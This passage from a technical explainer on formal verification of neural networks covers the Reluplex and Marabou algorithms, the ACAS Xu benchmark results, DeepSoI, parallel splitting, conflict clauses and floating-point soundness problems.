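When such bounds determine a ReLU's phase, Reluplex no longer has to repair that ReLU or split on it. A positive lower bound on $f$ shows that the ReLU is active, even if the bounds on $b$ do not determine its phase.

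In the UNSAT example, this removes the need for the split. Both $b_1$ and $b_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives $y \le 2$, which does not contradict $y \ge 1.5$. But solving the same row for $f_1$ gives $f_1 = y - f_2$, so $f_1$ is at least $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and ReLU 1 must be active. By the same argument, $f_2$ is at least 0.5 and ReLU 2 must be active. The active ReLUs require $x \ge 0.5$ and $-x \ge 0.5$, which is a contradiction.

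Bound derivation takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile for ReLU networks. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Often, after the program had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the others.

### Undoing several splits at once

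A contradiction appears when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The simplest response, undoing the latest split and trying its other branch, can waste a lot of work. Suppose the search is eight splits deep when Reluplex derives a contradiction that follows from the first five splits alone. The other branches of splits 6, 7 and 8 would all lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex undoes those three splits together and goes straight to the other branch of split 5. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, known as back-jumping.

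Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut that skips a thin slice of the search space. If the lower bound of $b$ is only slightly negative, Reluplex can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. A solution to the narrowed query also solves the original one. If the narrowed query has no solution, the original might still have one in the skipped slice, so this shortcut can't establish UNSAT by itself.

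### Soundness, completeness and termination

Suppose first that Reluplex returns SAT. Pivots never change the solutions of the tableau, and updates keep every row true, so the final values satisfy the network's original equations. Bounds only get tighter during the search, so values within the final bounds are also within the original ones. Reluplex has also checked every ReLU pair, so the values solve the original query.

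Reluplex never returns UNSAT for a query that has a solution. At every split, the solution's value of $b$ is either at least 0 or at most 0, so the solution belongs to at least one of the two branches. Derived bounds never exclude it, because they follow from constraints that it satisfies. Simplex cannot fail in a branch that contains the solution, because failure means that no values within the bounds satisfy the row. At least one branch therefore never fails, which rules out UNSAT.

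Katz and colleagues show that Reluplex is complete, meaning that some sequence of steps always leads to a verdict. One such sequence splits on every ReLU at the start and then solves each resulting linear program with simplex. The split rule in the 2017 paper changes only the bounds of $b$, which does not fully enforce the ReLU's phase. In the UNSAT example, it would let $f_1$ stay at 1.5. A later version of the rule adds the missing constraints.

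Splitting on every ReLU would be too slow, so the practical strategy needs its own guarantee that it stops. Simplex can cycle through the same tableaux, but pivot rules such as Bland's rule, which always picks the eligible variable with the lowest number, prevent this. Repairs could also loop forever, so each ReLU receives only a limited number before a split fixes its phase. Because the network has a finite number of ReLUs, the search must end.

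### Keeping rounding errors small

These proofs assume exact arithmetic. SMT solvers usually provide it by storing numbers as fractions, but the fractions can become very long, and a query on a large network may need millions of pivots. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so they used double-precision numbers instead and added safeguards.

The program tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers, since these magnify errors. After every 5,000 pivots it also measures how far the current values have drifted from the original equations. If $\alpha(v)$ is the current value of variable $v$ and $T_0$ is the original tableau with basic variables $B_0$, the accumulated error is

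$$\sum_{i \in B_0} \Big|\, \alpha(x_i) - \sum_{j \notin B_0} (T_0)_{ij}\, \alpha(x_j) \Big|.$$

If the error exceeds $10^{-6}$, the program rebuilds the current tableau from the original one. Rebuilding takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so it introduces less error. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

Katz and colleagues wrote that these safeguards increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness, because an undetected rounding error can still change a verdict. When Wang, Pei and colleagues reran the ACAS Xu experiments for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), Reluplex reported false counterexamples for two networks that satisfy property 2, which they attributed to a rounding bug. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) also reports one incorrect result from a separate run of Reluplex.

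### The 2017 comparison with other solvers

The first experiment was the comparison on eight simple queries described above. These are the results solver by solver:

| Solver | Queries solved | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | about 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on all three queries that Gurobi solved, even with the loose encoding that Katz and colleagues gave it. All eight queries had solutions, so the experiment tested how well the solvers find a satisfying input but not how well they prove that none exists.

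### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The main experiment did test proofs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, in which the lowest score is the best. The times and splits in the table are totals over all networks for which Reluplex reached a verdict.

| | Rule | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
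| 2 | Same region: "clear of conflict" is never worst | 36 | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never best | 42 | UNSAT | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: "clear of conflict" is never best | 42 | UNSAT | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" is best | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 | 58,914 |
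| 6 | Distant intruder, not ahead: "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | UNSAT | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn is ever best | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is best | 1 | SAT | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" is best | 1 | UNSAT | 27.7 | 227,002 |
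| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Of the 171 combinations of a network and a property, Reluplex proved the property for 130, reported violations in 36 and timed out on five. The verdicts took about ten days of computing in total.

Split counts show how much of the search Reluplex avoided. For property 1, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47. A complete tree of that depth would have about 140 trillion branches, but Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network. The deepest search, for property 8, reached only 69 nested splits in a network with 300 ReLUs.

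When checking property 8, Reluplex found a real fault, an encounter in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table it was trained to imitate. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and Reluplex confirmed it. Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it. The violations of property 2 were much more numerous but turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

The short descriptions make some of the proofs sound broader than they are. These are the exact input regions, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

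| | Distance $\rho$ | Angle to intruder $\theta$ | Intruder's heading $\psi$ | Own speed | Intruder's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | at least 55,947.691 | any | any | at least 1145 | at most 60 |
| 3 | 1500 to 1800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | at least 3.10 | at least 980 | at least 960 |
| 4 | 1500 to 1800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | at least 1000 | 700 to 800 |
| 5 | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.005$ | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 |
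| 6 | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to $\pi$, or $-\pi$ to −0.7 | $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.005$ | 100 to 1200 | 0 to 1200 |
| 7 | 0 to 60,760 | any | any | 100 to 1200 | 0 to 1200 |
| 8 | 0 to 60,760 | $-\pi$ to $-0.75\pi$ | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1200 | 600 to 1200 |
| 9 | 2000 to 7000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.01$ | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| 10 | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to $\pi$ | $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.01$ | 900 to 1200 | 600 to 1200 |

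The proof of property 5, for example, covers an intruder approaching from the left only if its heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite to the aircraft's own. Property 4 allows a single heading. Property 7 restricts neither angle, and its region has more than a hundred million times the volume of property 5's. This size is probably a large part of why property 7 timed out, though Katz and colleagues say that the particular network was also difficult.

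### Local and global robustness

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check whether small changes to an input can change the advice. They call a network $\delta$-locally-robust at a point $x$ if it gives the same advisory for every $x'$ that satisfies

$$\max_i |x_i - x'_i| \le \delta.$$

This region is a box around $x$, so it needs only a lower and an upper bound for each input. The experiment covered five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network, each with five values of $\delta$. The table lists the points for which a violation exists and the running times for three of the points.

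| $\delta$ | Points with a violation | Point 1 (seconds) | Point 3 (seconds) | Point 5 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 4 | 135 | 863 | 14,560 |
| 0.075 | 1 and 4 | 239 | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.05 | 1 and 4 | 24 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.025 | none | 609 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.01 | none | 57 | 1 | 6 |

At points 1 and 4, the largest safe $\delta$ therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and more queries could narrow this range by repeatedly halving it. Proofs quickly become harder as the box grows. At point 5, making the box ten times as wide increased the time from six seconds to over four hours.

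A local robustness result covers only the neighbourhood of one point. Global robustness requires that whenever any two inputs in the domain differ by at most $\delta$, each output differs by at most $\varepsilon$. Katz and colleagues check this with a single query containing two copies of the network, one for each input. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the query has to cover the whole input domain. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

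### The same properties today

Other tools soon overtook Reluplex on its own benchmark. Wang and colleagues built a verifier called Neurify, which computes tight bounds on a network's outputs and splits ReLUs when the bounds are too loose to settle the property. It decided all the networks for property 1 in a total of 459 seconds, while Reluplex ran for more than 443,000 seconds on their machine and still timed out on some of them. The speedup ranged from about 7 times for property 2 to almost 150,000 times for property 6. Neurify was faster partly because it could use all eight processor cores, while Reluplex ran on one.

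The algorithm still has some users. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, builds on it to verify convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

The ten properties are now easy for the best tools. The 2026 competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. All three verifiers ran on graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use, so better algorithms explain only part of the improvement since 2017.

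Many of these queries need no case splits. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the competition, solved 92 of the 186 queries without splitting. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then computes bounds.

Property 7 took longer to decide than most. Reluplex timed out again when Wang and colleagues gave it a full day. Their earlier verifier, ReluVal, decided the property in two and a half hours, and Neurify took just over nine minutes. Three tools solved every query in the 2026 competition, so each of them decided property 7 in less than two minutes. The competition's published totals combine all ten properties, so they do not show whether property 7 holds.

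## How does Marabou search, and what replaced Reluplex inside it?

Marabou appeared in 2019 as a rewrite of Reluplex, and its first version searched in much the same way. It found values that satisfied the equations and bounds, repaired the ReLUs they violated, and split on any ReLU that kept failing. The current version still solves linear constraints and splits on ReLUs, but it does much more work on bounds, and a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the repairs.

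### The 2019 rewrite

Reluplex relied on an outside program, GLPK, for its simplex steps. Passing queries and results back and forth slowed the search, and GLPK was hard to adapt to neural networks. For example, a standard simplex solver tends to push variables to one of their bounds, while a ReLU constraint may need a value in between. Marabou's developers therefore wrote their own simplex solver.

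Unlike Reluplex, which derived bounds from single constraints, Marabou stored the network's layers and could express the bounds of each hidden node in terms of the network's inputs. It also accepted piecewise-linear functions besides ReLU, starting with the maximum of several values, and could divide a query among several processor cores.

On 180 ACAS Xu queries with four cores, the first version of Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal, which relied more on bounds computed across the whole network. Marabou matched ReluVal's speed only with many more cores. Later versions focused much more on computing bounds.

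### Preprocessing

Version 2.0 starts by simplifying the query. It adds the auxiliary variable for each ReLU and then repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints. When the bounds fix a ReLU's phase, the ReLU becomes an ordinary linear constraint. Marabou also merges variables that must be equal and removes variables that can take only one value.

In the $|x|$ network with $x$ between 0 and 1, the bounds fix the phases of both ReLUs, so the network reduces to $y = x$. Merging variables changes their numbering, so Marabou keeps a table of old and new numbers so that it can report a counterexample in the user's own variables.

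The first version also propagated bounds at this stage, but on some queries this took up much of the running time. Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made it about 60 times faster.

### Bound propagation through the network

Marabou next computes a range for every node, one layer at a time. The simplest method uses intervals and bounds each node's weighted sum $b$ by the same rule that Reluplex applies to a row of its tableau. If the bounds are $l$ and $u$, the ReLU's output lies between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$, and Marabou uses that range to bound the next layer. For $|x|$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, this again gives only $y \le 2$, which is too loose to rule out $y \ge 1.5$.

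Marabou's default method keeps track of how the nodes depend on each other. It goes by two names, DeepPoly and CROWN, because two research groups developed versions of it. Instead of two numbers, it gives each ReLU two straight lines. If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the lines are

$$
\lambda b \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{u(b - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \lambda = 0 \text{ or } 1.
$$

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The triangle has two lower edges, $f \ge 0$ and $f \ge b$, and DeepPoly keeps one of them. It chooses $f \ge b$ if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and $f \ge 0$ otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the lines. If the phase of the ReLU is known, both lines coincide with the ReLU.

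To find an upper bound for a node, the method starts from the node's weighted sum and works backwards. It replaces each $f$ by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. It then replaces each $b$ by its own weighted sum over the previous layer, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. For $|x|$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the upper line of each ReLU is $(b+1)/2$, so

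$$
y = f_1 + f_2 \;\le\; \frac{b_1 + 1}{2} + \frac{b_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{-x + 1}{2} = 1.
$$

The query "is $y$ at least 1.5?" is therefore UNSAT, and Marabou needs neither a split nor a simplex step to show it.

However, the linear method is not always tighter. Let $x$ range from $-1$ to 2. DeepPoly then uses $f_1 \ge b_1$ for the first ReLU and $f_2 \ge 0$ for the second, which gives $y \ge x$ and hence only $y \ge -1$. Intervals give the exact lower bound, $y \ge 0$. For the upper bound, the linear method gives the exact value of 2, while intervals give 3. Marabou can use both methods and keep the tighter bound on each side.

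Version 2.0 includes seven such analyses. The more computationally demanding ones solve a linear or mixed-integer program for individual nodes. Marabou repeats the default analysis whenever the search reaches a new state, because a split makes the lines of one ReLU exact. This tightens the ranges in later layers and may settle the phases of other ReLUs without further splits.

### DeepSoI

If the bounds do not decide the query, Marabou begins a search, which Isac describes in his tutorial as a loop. A linear solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, and Marabou checks those values against the activation functions. If the values violate any of them, Marabou splits the query and repeats the process on each part.

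Just before the split, DeepSoI tries to turn values that satisfy only the linear constraints into a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to avoid Reluplex's cycles of repairs, which only a split was sure to end. DeepSoI looks for values that violate the ReLUs as little as possible while satisfying the equations, the bounds and the triangle around each ReLU.

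It measures the violation of a single ReLU by

$$
E = \min(f - b,\; f).
$$

The first term is 0 if the ReLU satisfies the constraint for its active case, and the second is 0 if it satisfies the constraint for its inactive case. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, so the sum of $E$ over all ReLUs is 0 exactly when every ReLU constraint holds. This sum is the "sum of infeasibilities" in the paper's title.

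A linear solver cannot minimise a sum of minimums directly. But if one chooses either $f - b$ or $f$ for each ReLU in advance, the cost becomes linear and the solver can handle it. Wu and colleagues call such a choice a phase pattern. A network with $n$ undecided ReLUs has $2^n$ patterns, so DeepSoI samples them instead of trying them all:

1. Find any solution of the relaxed problem. If there is none, return UNSAT.
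2. Take the phase pattern that matches this solution and minimise its cost.
3. If the minimum is 0, return SAT with the current values as the counterexample.
4. Otherwise, pick a ReLU at random, switch its term, and minimise the new cost.
5. Accept the switch if the cost has not risen. If it has risen from $c$ to $c'$, accept with probability $e^{-\beta(c' - c)}$.
6. Go back to step 3, or give up after $T$ rejected switches and let Marabou split.

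Occasionally accepting an increase lets the search leave a pattern from which every single switch looks worse. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $T$ to 2. With this $\beta$, DeepSoI accepts an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1%.

The $|x|$ network is small enough that we can list every pattern. We ask whether $y$ can be at least 0.5 when $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1.

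| Term for ReLU 1 | Term for ReLU 2 | Total cost | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 - b_1$ | $f_2 - b_2$ | $y$ | 0.5 |
| $f_1 - b_1$ | $f_2$ | $y - x$ | 0, at $x = 0.5$ for example |
| $f_1$ | $f_2 - b_2$ | $y + x$ | 0, at $x = -0.5$ for example |
| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | 0.5 |

Suppose the linear solver first returns $x = 0$, $f_1 = 0.5$ and $f_2 = 0$. These values satisfy the relaxed problem but violate ReLU 1. Since $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both 0, which counts as active, DeepSoI starts with the pattern in the first row. That pattern's minimum is 0.5, so there is no counterexample with both ReLUs active. Switching either ReLU gives a pattern with a minimum of 0, and therefore a counterexample.

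A positive minimum rules out only one pattern, so proving UNSAT this way would require checking every pattern, which is infeasible for a large network. Marabou still proves UNSAT by splitting until the bounds or the linear solver reveal a contradiction in every branch. If a counterexample exists, DeepSoI will eventually find one with probability 1, but Wu and colleagues do not guarantee how long this takes.

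### Choosing which ReLU to split

The sampling also shows which ReLUs matter most. Whenever DeepSoI tries switching a ReLU, it records the size of the change in cost, $\Delta$, and updates a running average that Wu and colleagues call the pseudo-impact:

$$
PI \leftarrow \gamma\, PI + (1 - \gamma)\,\Delta.
$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so recent measurements count most. In the example above, switching ReLU 2 lowers the cost by 0.5, which raises its pseudo-impact from 0 to 0.25. When Marabou has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the highest pseudo-impact, because a large impact suggests that fixing the phase will either bring the search close to a counterexample or make the branch clearly impossible. The averages are unreliable at first, so Marabou uses a different rule for the first few levels of splits.

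### How much DeepSoI helped

Wu and colleagues tested these ideas on 990 queries about 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. The networks classified images or estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Each run used one thread and had a one-hour time limit, and every configuration started from the same DeepPoly bounds.

| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Split as soon as the relaxed solution violates a ReLU | 463 |
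| Mixed-integer encoding | 673 |
| DeepSoI with the same splitting rule as the first row | 711 |
| DeepSoI with pseudo-impact | 730 |

The first and third rows differ only in the use of DeepSoI, so DeepSoI accounts for the 248 extra queries solved. On one taxiing network, the number solved rose from 2 to 70 out of 90. The splitting rule made much less difference, and the older rule was better on some networks.

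DeepSoI can slow the search on easy queries. On one traffic-sign network, the older splitting rule solved all 90 queries both with and without DeepSoI, but took 7,507 seconds in total with it and 4,456 without it. None of these configurations used Reluplex's repairs, so the table doesn't compare the old and new procedures directly. Wu and colleagues state in their description of version 2.0 that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in practice.

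DeepSoI can speed up proofs as well as the search for counterexamples, because Marabou's simplex solver derives new bounds while it minimises the cost function, and these bounds remain valid afterwards. In an experiment with a fixed splitting order, raising $T$ from 1 to 4 cut the average number of search states from 12,948 to 5,586 on UNSAT queries that every setting solved. The average time was lowest at $T = 3$, because each state takes longer when DeepSoI tries more patterns.

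Wu and colleagues also compared DeepSoI with AutoAttack, a strong algorithm that only looks for counterexamples. Here, a counterexample is a small change to an image that makes a classifier change its answer. For 120 pairs of an image and a network, they took the smallest change that AutoAttack found and used Marabou to search for a smaller one. Marabou found one in 53.3% of the cases, with an average reduction of 26.3%.

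### Split-and-conquer

A split produces two independent queries, so separate processors can work on them. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, developed a method called split-and-conquer when Marabou still used the Reluplex procedure. Marabou first divides the query into one part per processor and gives each part a short time limit. If a part times out, Marabou divides it again, into four parts in their experiments, and gives each new part a limit 1.5 times as long. The whole query is SAT as soon as one part is SAT, and UNSAT only if every final part is UNSAT.

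A run that times out produces no verdict, but such runs are always a minority. Suppose an UNSAT query starts as a single run, and each of the $t$ runs that time out creates $N$ new ones. There are then $Nt + 1$ runs in total, so fewer than one in $N$ times out, or less than a quarter with four parts per split. Their share of the computing time can be larger, because each uses its full time limit.

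There are two ways to divide a query. Input splitting cuts the range of one input in half. If $x_1$ lies between $-2$ and 1, for example, one part covers $-2$ to $-0.5$ and the other $-0.5$ to 1. ReLU splitting fixes the phase of a ReLU, as in the ordinary search. Wu and colleagues compared the two on 680 queries, with an hour for each:

| Networks | Inputs | Queries | One core, no division | Eight cores, input splitting | Eight cores, ReLU splitting |
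|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

Input splitting worked best for ACAS Xu. On the image networks, it solved fewer queries with eight cores than Marabou solved with one core and without dividing the query. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 hardly changes the bounds on the hidden nodes, so each part is almost as hard as the original query. Version 2.0 therefore uses input splitting by default only for networks with ten inputs or fewer.

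ReLU splitting works well only if both parts are easier than the original. If one split creates parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another creates parts that take 150 and 160, two processors finish the second pair almost twice as fast. To predict the balance, Wu and colleagues use a ReLU's polarity,

$$
p = \frac{u + l}{u - l},
$$

where $l$ and $u$ are again the bounds on its input. A ReLU with bounds of $-1$ and 1 has polarity 0, and its two phases are equally wide. With bounds of $-1$ and 9, the polarity is 0.8, and the active part is likely to be nearly as hard as the original query. Marabou picks the ReLU with polarity closest to 0 among those in the early layers, where fixing a phase affects the most other nodes.

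Before dividing the query, Marabou can temporarily put each lopsided ReLU in its narrower phase and try to solve the resulting query within two seconds. If this proves UNSAT, the ReLU must be in the other phase, and Marabou can fix it there permanently. Marabou solved 554 queries with ReLU splitting alone. Adding this step, exploring the wider phase first, and switching to input splitting for ACAS Xu raised the total to 574. Neurify solved 533 of the same queries.

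Wu and colleagues also ran five of the hardest UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu on a cloud service, with up to 1,000 workers. The running time fell steadily as they added workers, up to more than a hundred, and levelled off once a query took only a few minutes.

Version 2.0 has a second parallel mode, in which every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed. DeepSoI makes random choices, so one processor may find a counterexample much sooner than the others.

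### Version 2.0 against an early version

To measure the combined effect of the changes, Wu and colleagues ran Marabou 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications. Each run was limited to one core and one hour, and version 2.0 used its own simplex solver instead of a commercial one. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

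The gains varied widely, even within one application. Among queries about whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, one took the early version 1,763 seconds and version 2.0 half a second. The early version timed out on several others that version 2.0 proved UNSAT, one of them in four minutes. But the early version also solved some queries in a fraction of a second that took version 2.0 more than ten seconds. Most of these large differences, in either direction, were on SAT queries, where luck matters because a search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from DeepSoI, better bounds or more efficient code.

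### Conflict clauses

When a branch fails, the solver has learned that a certain combination of ReLU phases cannot occur in a violation. It can record this as a conflict clause. Take $|x|$ again, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and the query $y \ge 0.5$. If both ReLUs are active, $x$ must be 0, and then $y$ is 0 as well. The conflict clause is

$$
\neg r_1 \vee \neg r_2,
$$

where $r_i$ means that ReLU $i$ is active. If the solver later makes ReLU 1 active, the clause immediately tells it that ReLU 2 must be inactive.

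Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers have used such clauses for decades, but Marabou still lacked them when version 2.0 came out. A clause that lists every split on a failed branch is of little use within the same search, because every other branch differs from it in at least one of those splits. One solution is to find out which splits caused the failure, which Isac and colleagues do in PICID by analysing Marabou's proofs of UNSAT. The other is to save the clauses for later queries.

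Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) take the second route in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Many tasks involve a long series of similar queries about one network. A clause from one query remains valid for another if the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. If a combination of phases cannot produce a violation in a region, it cannot produce one in any part of that region.

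A clause learned on a small region may not hold on a larger one that contains it. For $x$ between $-1$ and 0.4, the query $y \ge 0.5$ has no solution with ReLU 1 active, because $y$ then equals $x$. The solver can therefore record the clause $\neg r_1$. If it kept this clause after the region grew to $-1 \le x \le 1$, it would miss every counterexample between 0.5 and 1.

Elsaleh and colleagues added CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false formulas, to Marabou. At each search state, Marabou propagates bounds, then passes the current ReLU phases to CaDiCaL, which compares them with the stored clauses. If the phases contradict a clause, Marabou abandons the branch. If the clauses imply the phases of other ReLUs, Marabou adds these as new bounds.

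Their first test measured how far an image can change before a classifier's answer might change. This takes a series of queries with different radii around the image, and each query can reuse clauses from queries with larger radii. For 1,000 images of digits, the average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images for which Marabou finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

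The largest speedup, 1.92 times, came from input splitting. When a query times out and Marabou divides its input region, the new parts lie inside the old region, so they can inherit all of its clauses and reuse some of the work done before the timeout. On queries from training a network to certify the safe docking of a spacecraft, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. This average covers the 491 queries that needed splitting and excludes 189 easier ones, which had no clauses to inherit.

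A third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a classifier's answer. The final sets were almost the same size, averaging 844 pixels with clause reuse and 849 without it, although reuse shrank the set faster after about the first 20 seconds. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any clauses that Marabou could reuse.

### Free-form constraints and the Decima scheduler

Marabou 2.0's Python interface accepts constraints with more than ten kinds of non-linear function. Marabou can split piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum or the absolute value, into linear cases. Smooth functions can't be split this way, but for two of them, sigmoid and tanh, Marabou can gradually refine a linear approximation. For others, such as softmax, it has only a fixed relaxation, so it may fail to reach a verdict.

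This flexibility is useful for verifying Decima, a system that decides which job a computing cluster should run next. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (2022), Wu, Barrett and colleagues checked whether users could get ahead in the queue by exaggerating the size of their jobs. Simple policies such as first come, first served prevent this by design, but nobody knew whether Decima did.

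Decima treats each job as a graph whose nodes are stages of work, some of which must wait for others. It is a graph neural network, which means that nodes pass information along the edges of the graph. If $x_i$ holds the data about stage $i$, such as its expected duration and its number of tasks, Decima computes a summary

$$
e_i = g\Big(\sum_{j} f(e_j)\Big) + x_i,
$$

where the sum runs over the neighbouring stages from which $i$ receives information, and $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks. Another network turns each summary into a score, and the cluster runs the available stage with the highest score.

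For a given set of jobs, one can write out all these steps as a single network with more than 100 layers. This is difficult in ONNX, so the researchers entered the constraints through Marabou's Python interface. Marabou then derived the layers and the connections that skip layers from the constraints, and could propagate bounds through them as usual.

The property starts from a set of jobs for which Decima's next choice belongs to one user. Another user may then overstate the total duration $d$ and the number of tasks $t$ of each available stage in their own job. The new values $d'$ and $t'$ must satisfy

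$$
d \le d' \le \alpha_d\, d, \qquad t \le t' \le \alpha_t\, t, \qquad \frac{d'}{t'} \ge \frac{d}{t}.
$$

The constants $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_t$ limit the exaggeration, and the last condition prevents the average task from looking shorter than it is. This condition contains a fraction of two variables, but it is equivalent to the linear constraint $d' \ge (d/t)\,t'$ because $d$ and $t$ are known numbers. The property holds if no allowed set of false values gives any of the exaggerating user's stages the highest score.

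Checking this required tighter bounds than DeepPoly could provide, because errors build up over so many layers. Wu and colleagues therefore also propagate bounds backwards, starting from the assumption that a violation occurs. In one small example, the input region limits a hidden node to values between $-0.1$ and 1, while a violation would require the node to be $-1.5$ or less. The ranges do not overlap, so the property holds and no split is needed. This forward-backward analysis is now one of seven available in Marabou.

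A second technique handles the "or" in the query, which arises because any of several stages might rank first. All stages share the same scoring network, so the verifier can replace their summaries with one range that covers them all. If three summaries lie in $[-2, 2]$, $[-1, 3]$ and $[3, 5]$, the verifier first tries to prove the property for every value in $[-2, 5]$. If this fails, it checks the third stage separately and tries again with $[-2, 3]$ for the other two.

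Wu and colleagues found that the property held for the vast majority of the job sets they examined, but that in some cases a user could gain by exaggerating. They suggest that changing Decima's training might prevent this. Each proof covers one set of jobs with a fixed graph and a limited amount of exaggeration, so even many proofs do not show that Decima is safe from manipulation in general.

The researchers also studied sequences of decisions, because a false value might not bring a benefit until several steps later. At each step, their method finds the stages Decima could choose and follows each choice until the resulting sequence either matches a forbidden one or can no longer match one. Running a stage usually changes only one job, so the method can reuse the constraints for the other jobs. It assumes that no new jobs arrive during the sequence.

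## Can a verdict of "no violation" be trusted?

Users can catch a false counterexample, like those Reluplex reported for two ACAS Xu networks, by running the network on it. An UNSAT ("no violation") verdict comes with no input to run, so users have to trust that a large program, using rounded numbers over possibly millions of steps, never discarded a part of the input region that contained a violation.

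Since 2022, a version of Marabou has been able to support an UNSAT verdict with a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check. Certificates have already helped expose a wrong verdict, but they take a lot of computation and cover less than one might expect.

### How rounding leads to a wrong verdict

Most programs store numbers in floating point, which keeps about 7 significant decimal digits in single precision and about 16 in double. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the errors this can cause with $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision. The error occurs because $2^{24} + 1$ needs one binary digit too many, so the computer rounds it to $2^{24}$.

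Suppose a hidden node computes $b = x + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$, where $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. A verifier that calculates the upper bound of $b$ in single precision gets 0, so it treats the ReLU as always inactive and skips the active branch. If all the violations are in that branch, the verifier returns UNSAT for a property that is false.

Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but simplex repeatedly adds and subtracts multiples of equations, so errors can build up. The safeguards in Reluplex make this less likely but don't rule it out. Tools that only propagate bounds can guard against errors more easily, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the upper bound of $b$ then becomes 2, which is loose but safe. Mixed-integer solvers are harder to protect. Jia and Rinard (2020) reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical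 Error* that exact or conservative versions existed but were slow, and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

### Complete verifiers that were misled

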